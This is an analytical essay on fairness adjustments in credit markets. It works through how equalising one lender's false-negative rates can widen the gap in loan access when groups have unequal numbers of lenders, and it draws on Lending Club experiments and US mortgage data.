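The moral objection to levelling down is that it can harm one group without helping the other. If the lender rejects a tenth of group 0's good borrowers by lottery and treats group 1 as before, no mortgage holder gains a loan. The condition f0 = f1 doesn't prevent this, because it is met whether both values are 0.05 or 0.5. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell raised this objection in 2023 against methods that make strict equality the default goal, and Yang and colleagues cite them among the evidence that such methods frequently leave a group worse off.

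A lender can instead give priority to the group that fares worst. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares this Rawlsian aim, named after the philosopher John Rawls, with the egalitarian aim of shrinking the gap between groups. In its model, putting more weight on the egalitarian aim can lower the better-treated group's acceptance rate, while putting more weight on the Rawlsian aim never lowers either group's. Oracle changed its fairness toolkit in April 2024 to avoid solutions that make outcomes worse for a group, according to its *Release Notes*. A minimum approval rate for good borrowers would also rule out the worst cases.

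Defenders of equality can reply that ending unequal treatment has some value, which has to be weighed against the loans people lose. They can say this without holding that levelling down is best overall. A lender that turns away good borrowers more often because of their group treats them as having lower standing, and it stops doing so when the two groups' rejection rates for good borrowers match, whichever rate changed. Loans can also be worth more to people when others don't have them. For example, if both groups are bidding for the same houses, fewer loans to one group can lower the price the other pays.

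Another argument concerns incentives. Hardt and colleagues want the cost of poor predictions to fall on the lender, which can respond by collecting better data. A lender does have a reason to improve if it must turn away profitable customers in group 0 until it predicts group 1 better. But in the meantime the rejected customers are also harmed, and they have no influence over the lender's data.

None of these replies seems strong enough to make levelling down acceptable by default. The appeal to equal standing is probably the best, since it doesn't depend on house prices or on how a lender responds. It is weaker in a market where good borrowers in group 0 lose the only lender that would serve them while those in group 1 can still go to another.

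## Why adjusting only the lender that serves everyone can widen the gap

Equal opportunity treats a wrongful rejection the same in both groups, even though only people in group 1 have another lender to try. A lender that equalises its false-negative rates may therefore widen the gap between the groups in who gets a loan.

### What a second lender is worth

In Proposition 2, Gradwohl and colleagues calculate how much a group benefits from having more lenders to apply to. They consider two lenders that each satisfy equal opportunity and have the same false-negative rate, b. The lenders' mistakes are independent, so a good borrower's chance of rejection by one lender is the same whether or not the other has rejected them. In each group, a share γ, called the overlap, can apply to both lenders, and the rest can apply to only one.

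A good borrower with one lender has a probability b of getting no offer. A good borrower with two lenders gets no offer only if both reject them, which has probability b². For the whole group:

share without an offer = (1 − γ)b + γb² = b − γb(1 − b)

Subtracting one group's share from the other's removes the b that they have in common:

market gap = b(1 − b) × |γ0 − γ1|

In the mortgage market, everyone in group 1 can apply to both lenders and nobody in group 0 can, so the gap is b(1 − b), the chance that the whole-pool lender rejects a good borrower and the single-group lender approves them. If each lender rejects 20 per cent of good borrowers, 20 per cent of those in group 0 get no offer, compared with 4 per cent in group 1, and the gap is 16 points. The gap is largest, at 25 points, when b is 0.5. It is small when b is near 0, because few good borrowers need a second lender, and when b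 is near 1, because the second lender rejects most of them too.

Adding a second lender that serves only group 1, and whose mistakes are also independent, would cut the share of group 1 without an offer to 0.8 per cent and raise the gap to 19.2 points.

The overlap must be measured as a share of good borrowers, because only they count towards the market gap. Gradwohl and colleagues word this unclearly, although their proof includes only people who would repay. Suppose half of one group's applicants can use both lenders, but 80 per cent of its good borrowers can. If nobody in the other group can use both and b is 0.2, the true gap is 12.8 points. An auditor who used the share of all applicants would calculate 8 points. In the mortgage market the two calculations agree, because the overlap is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1 by either measure.

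### An adjustment that only takes loans away

Proposition 2 describes lenders that already satisfy equal opportunity. In Example 4, Gradwohl and colleagues give an extreme case of what can happen when a lender starts out failing it. The single-group lender makes no mistakes (g = 0), and the whole-pool lender makes mistakes only about group 1 (f0 = 0 and f1 > 0).

Before any adjustment, every good borrower has an offer, so the market gap is zero. The whole-pool lender approves all the good borrowers in group 0. It rejects some in group 1, but the single-group lender approves them all.

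The whole-pool lender still fails equal opportunity, so it levels down by rejecting a random share f1 of the good borrowers in group 0, who have no other lender. Nothing changes for group 1, and the market gap rises from zero to f1. The table shows the result with 50 good borrowers in each group and an f1 of 0.1.

| | Before | After levelling down |
|---|---|---|
| f0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| f1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
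| Good borrowers in group 0 with an offer | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Good borrowers in group 1 with an offer | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Market gap | 0 points | 10 points |

The whole-pool lender originally lost five customers through its mistakes, but those five people still got loans elsewhere. After the adjustment, it passes the equal-opportunity test, and five other people have no loan.

Example 4 depends on the whole-pool lender levelling down. If it levelled up instead, by approving everyone in group 1, the market gap would stay at zero. Which option costs the lender less depends on how many applicants would repay, so the example proves that an adjustment can do harm but doesn't show how often it will. The example also assumes that the single-group lender has a perfect record, which no real lender has.

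### Which way the gap moves

The harm doesn't require a perfect lender. A more general condition, which goes beyond the examples of Gradwohl and colleagues, follows from their model in a few lines. Keep the assumption that the two lenders' mistakes are independent, but let f0, f1 and g take any values. The share of good borrowers without an offer is f0 in group 0 and f1·g in group 1, so before the adjustment:

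market gap = |f0 − f1·g|

The adjustment gives the whole-pool lender the same false-negative rate, f, on both groups. The shares without an offer become f and f·g, and the gap becomes f(1 − g). If group 1 was not behind to begin with, the gap changes by:

(f − f0) + g(f1 − f)

The term f − f0 is the share of group 0's good borrowers who lose their only offer, and g(f1 − f) is the share of group 1's good borrowers who gain their first offer.

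Suppose the whole-pool lender is harsher on group 1, so that f1 is above f0, and the adjustment sets f somewhere from f0 to f1. Then neither part can be negative, and at least one is positive as long as the single-group lender makes some mistakes, so the gap widens. If the whole-pool lender is harsher on group 0, both parts have the opposite sign and the gap narrows.

The next table shows both cases for a single-group lender that rejects half of the good borrowers who apply to it. Each cell lists the share of good borrowers in group 0 with at least one offer, the same share for group 1, and the market gap.

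| | Harsher on group 1 (f0 = 0.10, f1 = 0.20) | Harsher on group 0 (f0 = 0.20, f1 = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 90%, 90%, gap 0 | 80%, 95%, gap 15 |
| Levelling down to f = 0.20 | 80%, 90%, gap 10 | 80%, 90%, gap 10 |
| Levelling up to f = 0.10 | 90%, 95%, gap 5 | 90%, 95%, gap 5 |

The results after adjustment are the same in both cases because they depend only on f and g, but the starting points differ. Before adjustment, a whole-pool lender that is harsher on mortgage holders offsets the advantage they get from having another lender (exactly, in this example), while one that is harsher on everyone else adds to that advantage.

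Group 1 can also start out behind if the whole-pool lender is very harsh on it and the single-group lender doesn't make up for this. With f0 at 0.02, f1 at 0.30 and g at 0.5, 15 per cent of group 1's good borrowers get no offer, compared with 2 per cent of group 0's. Levelling up replaces this 13-point gap with a 1-point gap in group 1's favour, while levelling down leaves group 1 ahead by 15 points. The adjustment narrows the gap only if it brings the common rate below 0.26.

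*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It proves that a regulator can limit unfairness across a whole market by checking each firm separately. If there are n firms, and the share of people who buy from any given firm differs between groups by at most ε, then the share who buy from no firm differs by at most nε.

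Their test is stricter than equal opportunity because it compares a firm's customers with everyone in each group, not just those who applied. The single-group lender fails it because it has no customers in group 0. The same comparison can be made among good borrowers alone. In the case where the two groups start level, suppose that anyone with two offers borrows from the whole-pool lender. That lender then serves 90 per cent of group 0's good borrowers and 80 per cent of group 1's, while the single-group lender serves none of group 0's and 10 per cent of group 1's. The two differences cancel, so 90 per cent of good borrowers in each group get a loan. Adjusting the whole-pool lender removes its difference but leaves the single-group lender's.

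### A wider gap is not always a loss

When the groups start level and the whole-pool lender levels up, the market gap grows from 0 to 5 points. Nobody loses an offer, and 5 per cent of group 1's good borrowers get a loan they couldn't get before. It would be odd to call this harmful merely because the people who gained were in the group with more lenders, but it could still hurt group 0 if the two groups compete for the same houses.

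The adjustment can instead narrow the gap when the whole-pool lender starts out harsher on group 0. If that lender adjusts by making fewer offers to group 1, the market gap falls from 15 points to 10, but no one in group 0 gains an offer and 5 per cent of group 1's good borrowers lose theirs. Anyone judging an adjustment therefore needs to know the share of good borrowers with an offer in each group, as well as the difference between the shares.

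Fixing the total number of offers can prevent a fairness adjustment from hurting some people without helping anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tested this in simulations of online advertising. When competition from other advertisers strongly affected who saw an ad, enforcing fairness left some users worse off and none better off. When the platform also had to show the ad as many times as before, women gained, men lost, and the platform bore more of the burden of fairness.

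A similar rule would only partly help in the two-lender market. Suppose the groups have equal numbers of good borrowers, who are equally likely to have a loan at first, and the whole-pool lender must make as many offers to good borrowers as before. The lender would set its false-negative rate to 0.15 for both groups. Five per cent of group 0's good borrowers would lose their only offer. The same number in group 1 would gain one, but half of them would already have an offer from the single-group lender. The gap would widen from zero to 7.5 percentage points, and fewer good borrowers would have a loan despite the unchanged number of offers.

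### When the lenders reject the same people

All these results assume independent mistakes. If the mistakes are correlated, the share of group 1's good borrowers whom both lenders reject is:

f1·g + ρ√(f1(1 − f1)g(1 − g))

ρ is the correlation between the lenders' decisions on good borrowers in group 1. It is zero if their mistakes are independent and positive if they tend to reject the same people. The square root is the product of the two decisions' standard deviations, and multiplying ρ by it converts the correlation into a share of people.

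Gradwohl and colleagues use this relationship in their Proposition 1, which concerns two lenders that serve everyone and each satisfy equal opportunity. The product of the two false-negative rates is then the same in both groups and cancels. If the rates are b1 and b2, the market gap is:

√(b1(1 − b1)b2(1 − b2)) × |ρ0 − ρ1|

In the earlier example from Dwork and Ilvento, each application has a false-negative rate of 0.25. The correlation between the two decisions is zero in the group where everyone has the same chance and one-third in the group where half are certain of approval. The formula gives 0.1875 × 1/3, or 6.25 percentage points, which matches the difference between 93.75 and 87.5 per cent.

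The mortgage market is easier to analyze using h, the share of good group 1 borrowers rejected by the whole-pool lender whom the single-group lender also rejects. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, h equals g. When the whole-pool lender overturns some of its rejections at random, h stays the same among those it still rejects. So if the whole-pool lender is harsher on group 1, the earlier formulas still hold with h in place of g. The table again uses f0 = 0.10, f1 = 0.20 and g = 0.5. After the adjustment, group 1 is ahead in every row except the last, where the groups are level.

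| Correlation, ρ | Also rejected by the single-group lender, h | Gap before | Gap after levelling up | Gap after levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0% | 10 (group 1 ahead) | 10 | 20 |
| −0.25 | 25% | 5 (group 1 ahead) | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 5 (group 0 ahead) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 10 (group 0 ahead) | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the single-group lender rejects everyone whom the whole-pool lender wrongly rejects. Having another lender therefore gives mortgage holders no extra access, and the market gap equals the difference between f0 and f1. The usual adjustment then closes the gap completely. Adjustment can also narrow the gap when the correlation is far below 1. In this example, levelling up does so once the correlation passes about 0.17, and levelling down once it passes 0.25.

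The lenders' mistakes are likely to be somewhat positively correlated even if they train on separate data. According to Cohen and colleagues, two independently trained classifiers will both fail on the same person at least as often as the product of their average error rates, because some people are harder to classify than others. Suppose half of the good borrowers in group 1 have long credit histories and half have short ones. The whole-pool lender rejects 5 per cent of those with long histories and 35 per cent of those with short ones, and the single-group lender rejects 20 and 80 per cent. The overall rates are still 20 and 50 per cent, and within each half the mistakes are independent. But 14.5 per cent of these borrowers get rejected by both lenders, instead of 10 per cent. Group 1 therefore starts 4.5 points behind, and levelling up now narrows the gap to 2.75 points.

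Lenders that share data are more likely to make errors on the same people. Cohen and colleagues describe a rare kind of qualified person who is missing from the shared records, so every classifier trained on those records may reject that person. In the two-lender model, the single-group lender's records are part of the whole-pool lender's, so a kind of mortgage holder missing from the larger set is missing from both.

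Evidence from hiring suggests that the correlation between firms' decisions varies a lot between markets. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) compared the number of applicants whom every employer rejected with the number expected if employers decided independently. Where employers screened applicants with the same vendor's algorithm, the number was significantly higher than expected. In data from an earlier study of 108 American employers that had no common screening procedure, it was close to the expected number. Lenders that rely on the same credit score are probably more like the employers that shared an algorithm, although neither dataset covers loans.

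### A high correlation can still leave many people with an offer

The correlation alone doesn't determine whether an adjustment will help. In the income-band example, the correlation between the lenders' decisions on group 1's good borrowers is about 0.49, almost as high as in the last row of the table above. But the single-group lender rejects so few people overall that it approves 30 of the 42 good borrowers the whole-pool lender rejects, so h is only 0.29 and group 1 starts out ahead.

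The whole-pool lender can satisfy equal opportunity in this example in several ways, described in the previous section, and they affect the market gap very differently. The gaps below are calculated from unrounded shares.

| Adjustment | Good borrowers in group 0 with an offer | Good borrowers in group 1 with an offer | Market gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 94.6% | 7.0 |
| Levelling up by lottery among rejected applicants | 87.6% | 96.4% | 8.9 |
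| Levelling up with a separate cut-off for group 1 | 87.6% | 94.6% | 7.0 |
| Levelling down by lottery | 81.1% | 94.6% | 13.5 |
| Same rule for both groups, fewest errors | 88.4% | 94.6% | 6.2 |
| Same rule for both groups, highest profit | 67.4% | 94.6% | 27.2 |

If the whole-pool lender uses a separate cut-off, the good borrowers it newly approves all come from group 1's second income band. The single-group lender already approves everyone in that band, so none of them gains a first offer. A lottery gives about 4 people in the lowest band their first offer. A lender that picks the safest of its rejected applicants tends to pick those most likely to have an offer elsewhere.

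The two adjustments that ignore group membership have almost opposite effects. The one with the fewest errors helps people in group 0's second income band, who have no other lender. Under the most profitable one, the lender that serves everyone rejects people in the third band. The mortgage holders it rejects all still have an offer from the single-group lender, but the people it rejects in group 0 lose their only offer.

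### When both lenders serve everyone

An adjustment can also create a gap when both groups have the same access to lenders. In Example 3, Gradwohl and colleagues construct a market that starts with no gap. A fairness adjustment then creates one by changing how the lenders' decisions correlate.

Suppose two lenders serve everyone and make no mistakes about group 0. Each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good borrowers in group 1, but they never reject the same person, so every good borrower has an offer. Both lenders then equalise their error rates by rejecting a random 10 per cent of good borrowers in group 0. If they choose whom to reject independently, 1 per cent of those borrowers lose both offers, and the market gap rises from zero to 1 percentage point.

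That is a tenth of the damage in Example 4, where the people who lost an offer had no alternative. If only one of these two lenders had adjusted, the other would still have approved everyone in group 0, and there would be no gap. A one-sided adjustment is therefore much more dangerous when access is unequal.

The same problem with correlation arises when places are limited. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2025) models colleges that choose from one pool of students. Even if both groups are equally represented at every level of each college's ranking, the group whose scores agree more closely across colleges has more students left without a place. A student in that group who does badly at one college will probably do badly at the next, while students in the other group have what Castera and colleagues call an "independent second chance".

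When colleges have limited places, making one group's scores more correlated helps the other group. More students in the first group fail to get in anywhere, so colleges lower their cut-offs to fill the places. In the lending model of Gradwohl and colleagues, the number of loans isn't fixed, so rejecting one person never helps another. If the whole-pool lender had limited money to lend, some of what it withheld from group 0 could go to other applicants, and levelling down would no longer be a pure loss.

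Having only one lender adjust might seem to be the cause of the trouble in the mortgage market. In *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) simulated a market of 50 employers in which only some followed a fairness rule. Those employers hired from two groups in proportion to the groups' sizes, while the rest hired whoever scored highest. When a given percentage of employers followed the rule, the market could achieve far less than that percentage of the benefit of full compliance.

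Wider adoption would bring more of that benefit, but in the mortgage market only the whole-pool lender can make the adjustment. The single-group lender has no second false-negative rate to equalise. Once the whole-pool lender has adjusted, every lender to which equal opportunity applies has met the requirement, but the gap of f(1 − g) remains. Dai and colleagues also found that employers can look very different depending on whether an auditor compares their hires with their own applicants or with the whole population. Equal opportunity differs from the stricter test of Thibodeau and colleagues in the same way.

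### If a second offer is worth something

The market gap does not count any benefit from having two offers. Gradwohl and colleagues show that if one offer is worth 1 and two together are worth k, the groups' expected values differ by |k − 2| times the gap from Proposition 1.

When lenders' decisions are more strongly correlated, the number of people who get no offer and the number who get two rise by the same amount. The group with the stronger correlation is therefore worse off if k is below 2 and better off if k is above 2.

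In the mortgage market, though, a much lower k can reverse which group is worse off, because only group 1 can get two offers. Suppose the single-group lender rejects everyone whom the whole-pool lender wrongly rejects. Before adjustment, 80 per cent of group 1's good borrowers have at least one offer, compared with 90 per cent of group 0's, but 50 per cent of group 1's have two. Group 1's expected value is 0.8 + 0.5(k − 1), which exceeds group 0's 0.9 once k passes 1.2. A second offer would need to add only a fifth of the value of the first, which seems possible if borrowers can use it to get a lower interest rate.

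In this case, the usual adjustment closed the market gap completely, but counting second offers changes that conclusion too. After the adjustment, the groups are equally likely to have at least one offer, but half of group 1's good borrowers still have two, so group 1 is ahead by 0.5(k − 1) in expected value. If k is above 1.1, this difference is larger than the one the adjustment was meant to correct.

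## The Lending Club experiment with mortgage holders as one group

Adjusting the whole-pool lender for fairness can widen the market gap, depending on which group it was harsher on and how many of the people it rejects the single-group lender would approve. Gradwohl and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on real loans. In their fourth experiment, modeled on the two-lender mortgage market, only the whole-pool lender adjusts for fairness. The gap grew in more than half of the trials when the classifiers were trained on 300 loans, and in none when they were trained on 100,000.

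### Personal loans, not mortgages

The loans come from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer platform where individual investors fund other people's borrowing. According to *Objective Bayesian Inference in Probit Models with Intrinsic Priors Using Variational Approximations*, they are unsecured personal loans, not mortgages, of 1,000 to 40,000 dollars, with a standard term of three or five years. In the sample described in *Fintech platforms*, about 78 per cent of the loans were for paying off credit cards or combining debts.

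Gradwohl and colleagues use a public file of about 890,000 loans from 2007 to 2015. It lacks the demographic data a fairness study would normally use, so they treat having a mortgage as the protected attribute. Borrowers report their own housing status, and *lendclub*, a packaged copy of the file, lists the possible answers as rent, own, mortgage and other.

Almost half of the borrowers in *Fintech platforms* had a mortgage, and 10 per cent owned a home outright. Group 0 therefore consists mainly of renters but also includes the outright owners, some of whom are probably in a stronger financial position than the mortgage holders.

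The classifiers use features of the loan and the borrower, including the interest rate, to predict whether the borrower will repay. Some records don't show the outcome because the file includes loans that borrowers were still paying off, according to NYC Data Science Academy's *Default Predictability with Lending Club* (2020). Researchers who want to predict default usually discard these loans. *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which used a later version of the file, dropped almost 800,000 unfinished loans and kept about 750,000.

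In *Chapter 2 Dataset*, an analysis of loans from 2007 to 2018 that left out the lowest-rated ones, borrowers repaid about 80 per cent of the loans that had ended. Three-year loans did better in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), where the platform wrote off 12.24 per cent of 894,013 such loans from 2013 to 2017.

### How often the gap grew

Experiment 4 uses two logistic regressions. The whole-pool lender's is trained on all kinds of borrowers, and the single-group lender's only on mortgage holders. Gradwohl and colleagues calculate the market gap before and after adjusting the whole-pool lender to satisfy equal opportunity. The table shows how often the gap was larger after the adjustment.

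| Training examples | Trials in which the gap grew (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 52.2 to 60.4% |
| 1,000 | 34.2 to 42.4% |
| 3,000 | 17.8 to 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 to 10.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.8 to 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 0% |

With 300 examples, the adjustment widened the gap in slightly more than half of the trials. With 1,000 or more, it usually didn't, and with 10,000 it widened the gap in fewer than one trial in ten. Gradwohl and colleagues summarise their experiments on their conference poster by saying that the gap often gets worse after adjustment. This fits experiment 4 only when the lenders have very little data.

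The intervals reflect the limited number of trials. Their widths are about what 500 trials at each size would produce. If there were 500, a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent would still be compatible with a result of zero. But every trial draws on the same file, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would vary between lenders or countries.

### Three experiments in which both lenders serve everyone

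In the other three experiments, both lenders take applications from both groups and both adjust for fairness. The lenders differ in the type of model they use, the loans they learn from, or both. In experiments 2 and 3, the researchers divide the loans by term, so the lenders have no training loans in common.

| Experiment | Models | Training data | Who adjusts | Gap grew at 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
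| 1 | Logistic regression and decision tree | Same loans | Both lenders | 30.0% |
| 2 | Two logistic regressions | Separated by loan term | Both lenders | 15.6% |
| 3 | Logistic regression and decision tree | Separated by loan term | Both lenders | 17.4% |
| 4 | Two logistic regressions | All borrowers; mortgage holders only | Whole-pool lender | 0% |

More data helped here too, but it didn't eliminate the harm. With 300 examples, the gap grew in 75.0 to 82.2 per cent of trials in experiment 1 and 75.6 to 82.8 per cent in experiment 2, according to Gradwohl and colleagues. At 100,000 examples, the intervals for experiments 2 and 3 overlap, so the difference between them may be chance. Experiment 1's interval is clearly higher, at 26.2 to 34.0 per cent.

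After two lenders that serve everyone have both adjusted, the market gap depends on how much more strongly their decisions correlate in one group than in the other. More records make each classifier more stable, but they don't necessarily make the correlation equal in the two groups. For example, the decisions of a logistic regression and a decision tree could still differ more often for renters than for mortgage holders, however many loans the models are trained on.

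In the theory's constructed examples, unequal access made an adjustment much more dangerous than differences in correlation did. Surprisingly, in the experiments with 100,000 loans, the market with unequal access was the only one where adjustment never widened the gap.

### How much it grew

These percentages count a tiny increase the same as a large one. An adjustment that widened the gap by 0.1 percentage points in 20 trials and narrowed it by 1 point in the other 80 would score 20 per cent, even though it narrowed the gap by 0.78 points on average.

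Gradwohl and colleagues describe one selected trial in which the gap grew 22-fold, from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The larger gap is still a difference between the groups of only 44 in every 10,000 good borrowers. Because the gap can't fall below zero, one that starts at 0.02 points can grow much more than it can shrink.

The same problem affects averages of such ratios. According to the poster, when the gap grew, it often grew by a large factor. A machine-written summary of the conference paper by Gradwohl and colleagues gives average factors of 19 for experiment 1, 1.3 for experiment 2 and 3.1 for experiment 3, all with 100,000 examples. A few trials in which the gap began close to zero could account for most of an average like 19. The average change in percentage points, including the trials where the gap narrowed, would be more useful to a regulator.

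There is also a reason to expect small gaps in these data. If borrowers repay 80 per cent of loans, a classifier that approves everyone is right 80 per cent of the time and has a false-negative rate of zero. A classifier that rejects only people more likely to default than to repay will turn away few good borrowers, so few will need a second lender. The bank described earlier, which lends only above a 70 per cent chance of repayment, would turn away many more. If the classifiers in the experiment use the usual 50 per cent cut-off, their results probably understate how much the gap could change at a lender with prices like that bank's.

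### Why more data helped

Gradwohl and colleagues attribute the decline in harmful adjustments to falling false-negative rates. Classifiers trained on more loans reject fewer good borrowers, which limits how much the false-negative rates can differ between groups.

This explains why the gap would get smaller, but not why an adjustment would stop widening it. In the earlier example where the groups start level, levelling up from rates of 10 and 20 per cent opened a gap of 5 points. Halving both rates would halve that gap to 2.5 points, but the adjustment would still have widened the gap between the groups, and the trial would still count as harmful.

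The harm would stop if the false-negative rates fell to zero. That seems unlikely here, because experiment 2 also uses two logistic regressions and the gap still grew in 15.6 per cent of its trials with 100,000 examples.

A better explanation may be that the whole-pool lender was harsher on people without a mortgage. In that case, equalising its false-negative rates for the two groups at a level between them narrows the market gap, however much the lenders' mistakes overlap. This is an inference, because Gradwohl and colleagues do not report which group had the higher rate.

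Other studies of Lending Club loans make it plausible. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) found a correlation with repayment of 0.092 for having a mortgage and −0.101 for renting. *Determinants of Default in P2P Lending* (Serrano-Cinca, Gutiérrez-Nieto and López-Palacios, 2015) also found that a borrower's housing situation helped to explain default. A classifier that learns this pattern, directly or through related features such as income, will tend to give mortgage holders higher estimates and so will usually reject fewer of the good borrowers among them.

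These correlations are weak, and 300 loans are too few to detect them reliably. The random error in a correlation is about 0.06 with 300 loans, which is not much smaller than 0.092, and about 0.003 with 100,000 loans. A whole-pool lender with little data might therefore be harsher on either group, depending on which loans are in its sample, while one with a lot of data would be harsher on the same group nearly every time.

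Small samples also make it hard for a lender to measure its own false-negative rates. Suppose its true rates are 3 per cent for group 0 and 2 per cent for group 1, and it sets the adjustment using 300 records. If half of the records come from each group and 80 per cent of the borrowers repaid, it has about 120 good borrowers per group. It would expect three or four wrongful rejections in group 0 and two or three in group 1. About 24 per cent of the time, group 1 would have more wrongful rejections by chance, and the lender would adjust in the wrong direction. The probability of this error falls to about 15 per cent with 1,000 records and 0.2 per cent with 10,000.

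The percentages in experiment 4 fall in the same way as these but are higher, as expected, because a small sample affects the classifier as well as the measurement of its mistakes. Random errors about which group is worse off would not by themselves push the share of harmful adjustments above half, so the result at 300 examples suggests that some adjustments also overshot and created new gaps.

Increasing overlap between the lenders' mistakes could also explain the results, because when the overlap is nearly complete, an adjustment narrows the gap regardless of which group the whole-pool lender was harsher on. The two logistic regressions learn from many of the same kinds of borrowers, so their predictions might well agree more often as random differences fade. The whole-pool lender's false-negative rates before adjustment would show which explanation is right. If f1 was usually higher than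 f0 at 100,000 examples, the overlap must be responsible.

### If the second lender served people without a mortgage

Swapping the groups would be a more demanding test. The single-group lender would serve only people without a mortgage, so they could apply to two lenders and mortgage holders to only one. Such a market is plausible, since Ray and colleagues suggest that policymakers could set up loans specifically for people in protected groups.

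Suppose the whole-pool lender again rejects 3 per cent of good borrowers without a mortgage and 2 per cent of those with one, and the new lender approves half of the good borrowers without a mortgage whom the whole-pool lender rejects. Then 1.5 per cent of good borrowers without a mortgage have no offer, compared with 2 per cent of those with one, a gap of 0.5 points. If the whole-pool lender levels up by cutting its rejection rate for good borrowers without a mortgage to 2 per cent, only 1 per cent of them have no offer, and the gap doubles to 1 point.

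More data would then make a wider gap more likely, because the whole-pool lender would be harsher on people without a mortgage in nearly every trial. The exception is when the new lender mostly repeats the whole-pool lender's mistakes. At these rates, levelling up narrows the gap if the new lender also rejects more than 80 per cent of the people concerned.

The zero in experiment 4 may be specific to a market where the group with more lenders is also the group that lenders consider safer, so it is only weak evidence that adjustment generally becomes harmless once lenders have enough data. However, the wider gap in the swapped market would favour people without a mortgage, and levelling up would take no offers away from anyone, so showing that the gap grew would not settle whether it is objectionable.

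### Limits of the Lending Club data

Everyone in the file received a loan, so the simulated lenders are choosing among people who had already passed a real lender's screening. *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* reports that Lending Club rejected about ten times as many loans as it issued, and the results can't show what would happen to the applicants it rejected. Past approvals can also bias false-negative rates in either direction. People with unusual finances are probably more common among the rejected applicants, and two lenders may disagree most about them.

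The interest rate creates another problem because Lending Club sets it after assessing the borrower. *Chapter 2 Dataset* explains that the platform gives each approved loan a grade and uses a fixed grid to convert it into an interest rate. Serrano-Cinca and colleagues found that this grade predicted default better than any other variable in their data. In *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment*, the interest rate had a correlation of −0.224 with repayment, compared with 0.066 for annual income.

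The interest rate thus gives both simulated lenders a third lender's opinion of every applicant, which a new lender would not normally have when deciding whether to make an offer. *Lending Club loan dataset for granting models* (2024), a version of the data for models that approve or reject applications, includes only information known when someone applies for a loan. Without the interest rate, the two lenders might disagree more often, and a second lender would then be more useful to the people who can borrow from it. Sharing the rate probably makes the lenders' mistakes overlap more, which would make adjustment look safer than it is.

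Logistic regressions and single decision trees are also simple models. A more flexible whole-pool classifier could come closer to the single-group lender's rule for mortgage holders, leaving fewer people for the second lender to rescue. It would also need more training loans to give stable results, so the training sizes in the table are not thresholds for other models.

Gradwohl and colleagues say on their poster that they ran many more experiments with similar findings and that their insights also hold for equalized odds and demographic parity. The mechanism carries over because the group with a second lender can still get more offers when the lender that serves everyone meets either requirement. Adjustments could widen the gap more or less often, though, because these requirements lead the lender to change different decisions.

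Having a mortgage is also a poor substitute for race or sex because it is itself a financial fact that helps predict repayment. Even two real protected attributes can give opposite results, as race and gender did in the loans that Coots and colleagues audited. Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the whole-pool lender's error separately for each attribute and can't infer it from the result for mortgage holders.

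## How far the mortgage market matches the model

In the Lending Club experiment, the lenders fit the model because the researchers built them that way. One lender served only mortgage holders, and every mortgage holder applied to both. American home lending is a good place to check whether real lenders and borrowers behave like this, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires most lenders to report each application, their decision and the applicant's race and sex. The FFIEC, a council of federal regulators that publishes the data, counted 4,782 institutions reporting for 2025 (FFIEC, 2026).

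Everyone in these data is applying for a mortgage, so having one no longer separates the groups. The groups here are mainly racial, and group 0 is whichever has fewer lenders available to it.

### Who lends to whom

Most home loans now come from mortgage companies, which take no deposits and have no branches. They made 64.2 per cent of home purchase loans in 2025, up from 44.6 per cent in 2018 (Richardson, *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, 2026). Banks' share fell from 42.5 to 30.1 per cent over the same period. Credit unions and other lenders made the remaining loans in 2025, about 6 per cent.

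None of these lenders can lawfully turn people away because of their race. Credit unions come closest in form to the single-group lender, because they lend only to members, who usually join through an employer, an association or the place where they live. But the clearest sorting in the data is by loan type. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against losses on loans to people who often have small deposits or weaker credit, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees loans to veterans. FHA loans made up 19.8 per cent of home purchase loans in 2023 and VA loans 10.6 per cent, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending*.

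Only 0.83 per cent of credit unions' loans in 2025 were FHA loans, against 13.35 per cent for all lenders combined, according to ACUMA (2026), a trade association for credit unions that lend on homes. More than 95 per cent of credit unions' loans were conforming, meaning they met the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. ACUMA warns that this concentration may limit credit unions' reach among first-time buyers, veterans, and Black and Hispanic members.

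Differences in credit scores and deposits make that plausible. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found a median credit score of 678 among Black applicants and 739 among White applicants. Among people whose loans they could follow, the median Black borrower borrowed 89 per cent of the home's value and the median White borrower 79 per cent.

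A buyer with a large deposit and a high credit score can usually choose between an FHA loan and a conventional one, which has no government backing. A buyer with a small deposit and a lower score may qualify only for the FHA loan. This resembles the model if we treat a lender that offers both kinds of loan as the whole-pool lender and one that offers only conventional loans as the single-group lender. The main difference is that every racial group includes some buyers who can use both lenders and some who can use only one, so the groups differ in the share of buyers who can use both.

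A lender's mix of loans also doesn't show whom it would have served. A credit union may have few FHA loans because it doesn't offer them or because few people apply for them. If it doesn't offer them, most buyers who need one won't apply, and a lender's false-negative rate counts only applicants. The credit union could therefore satisfy equal opportunity among its applicants and still have no loan that much of group 0 could use.

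### Redlining

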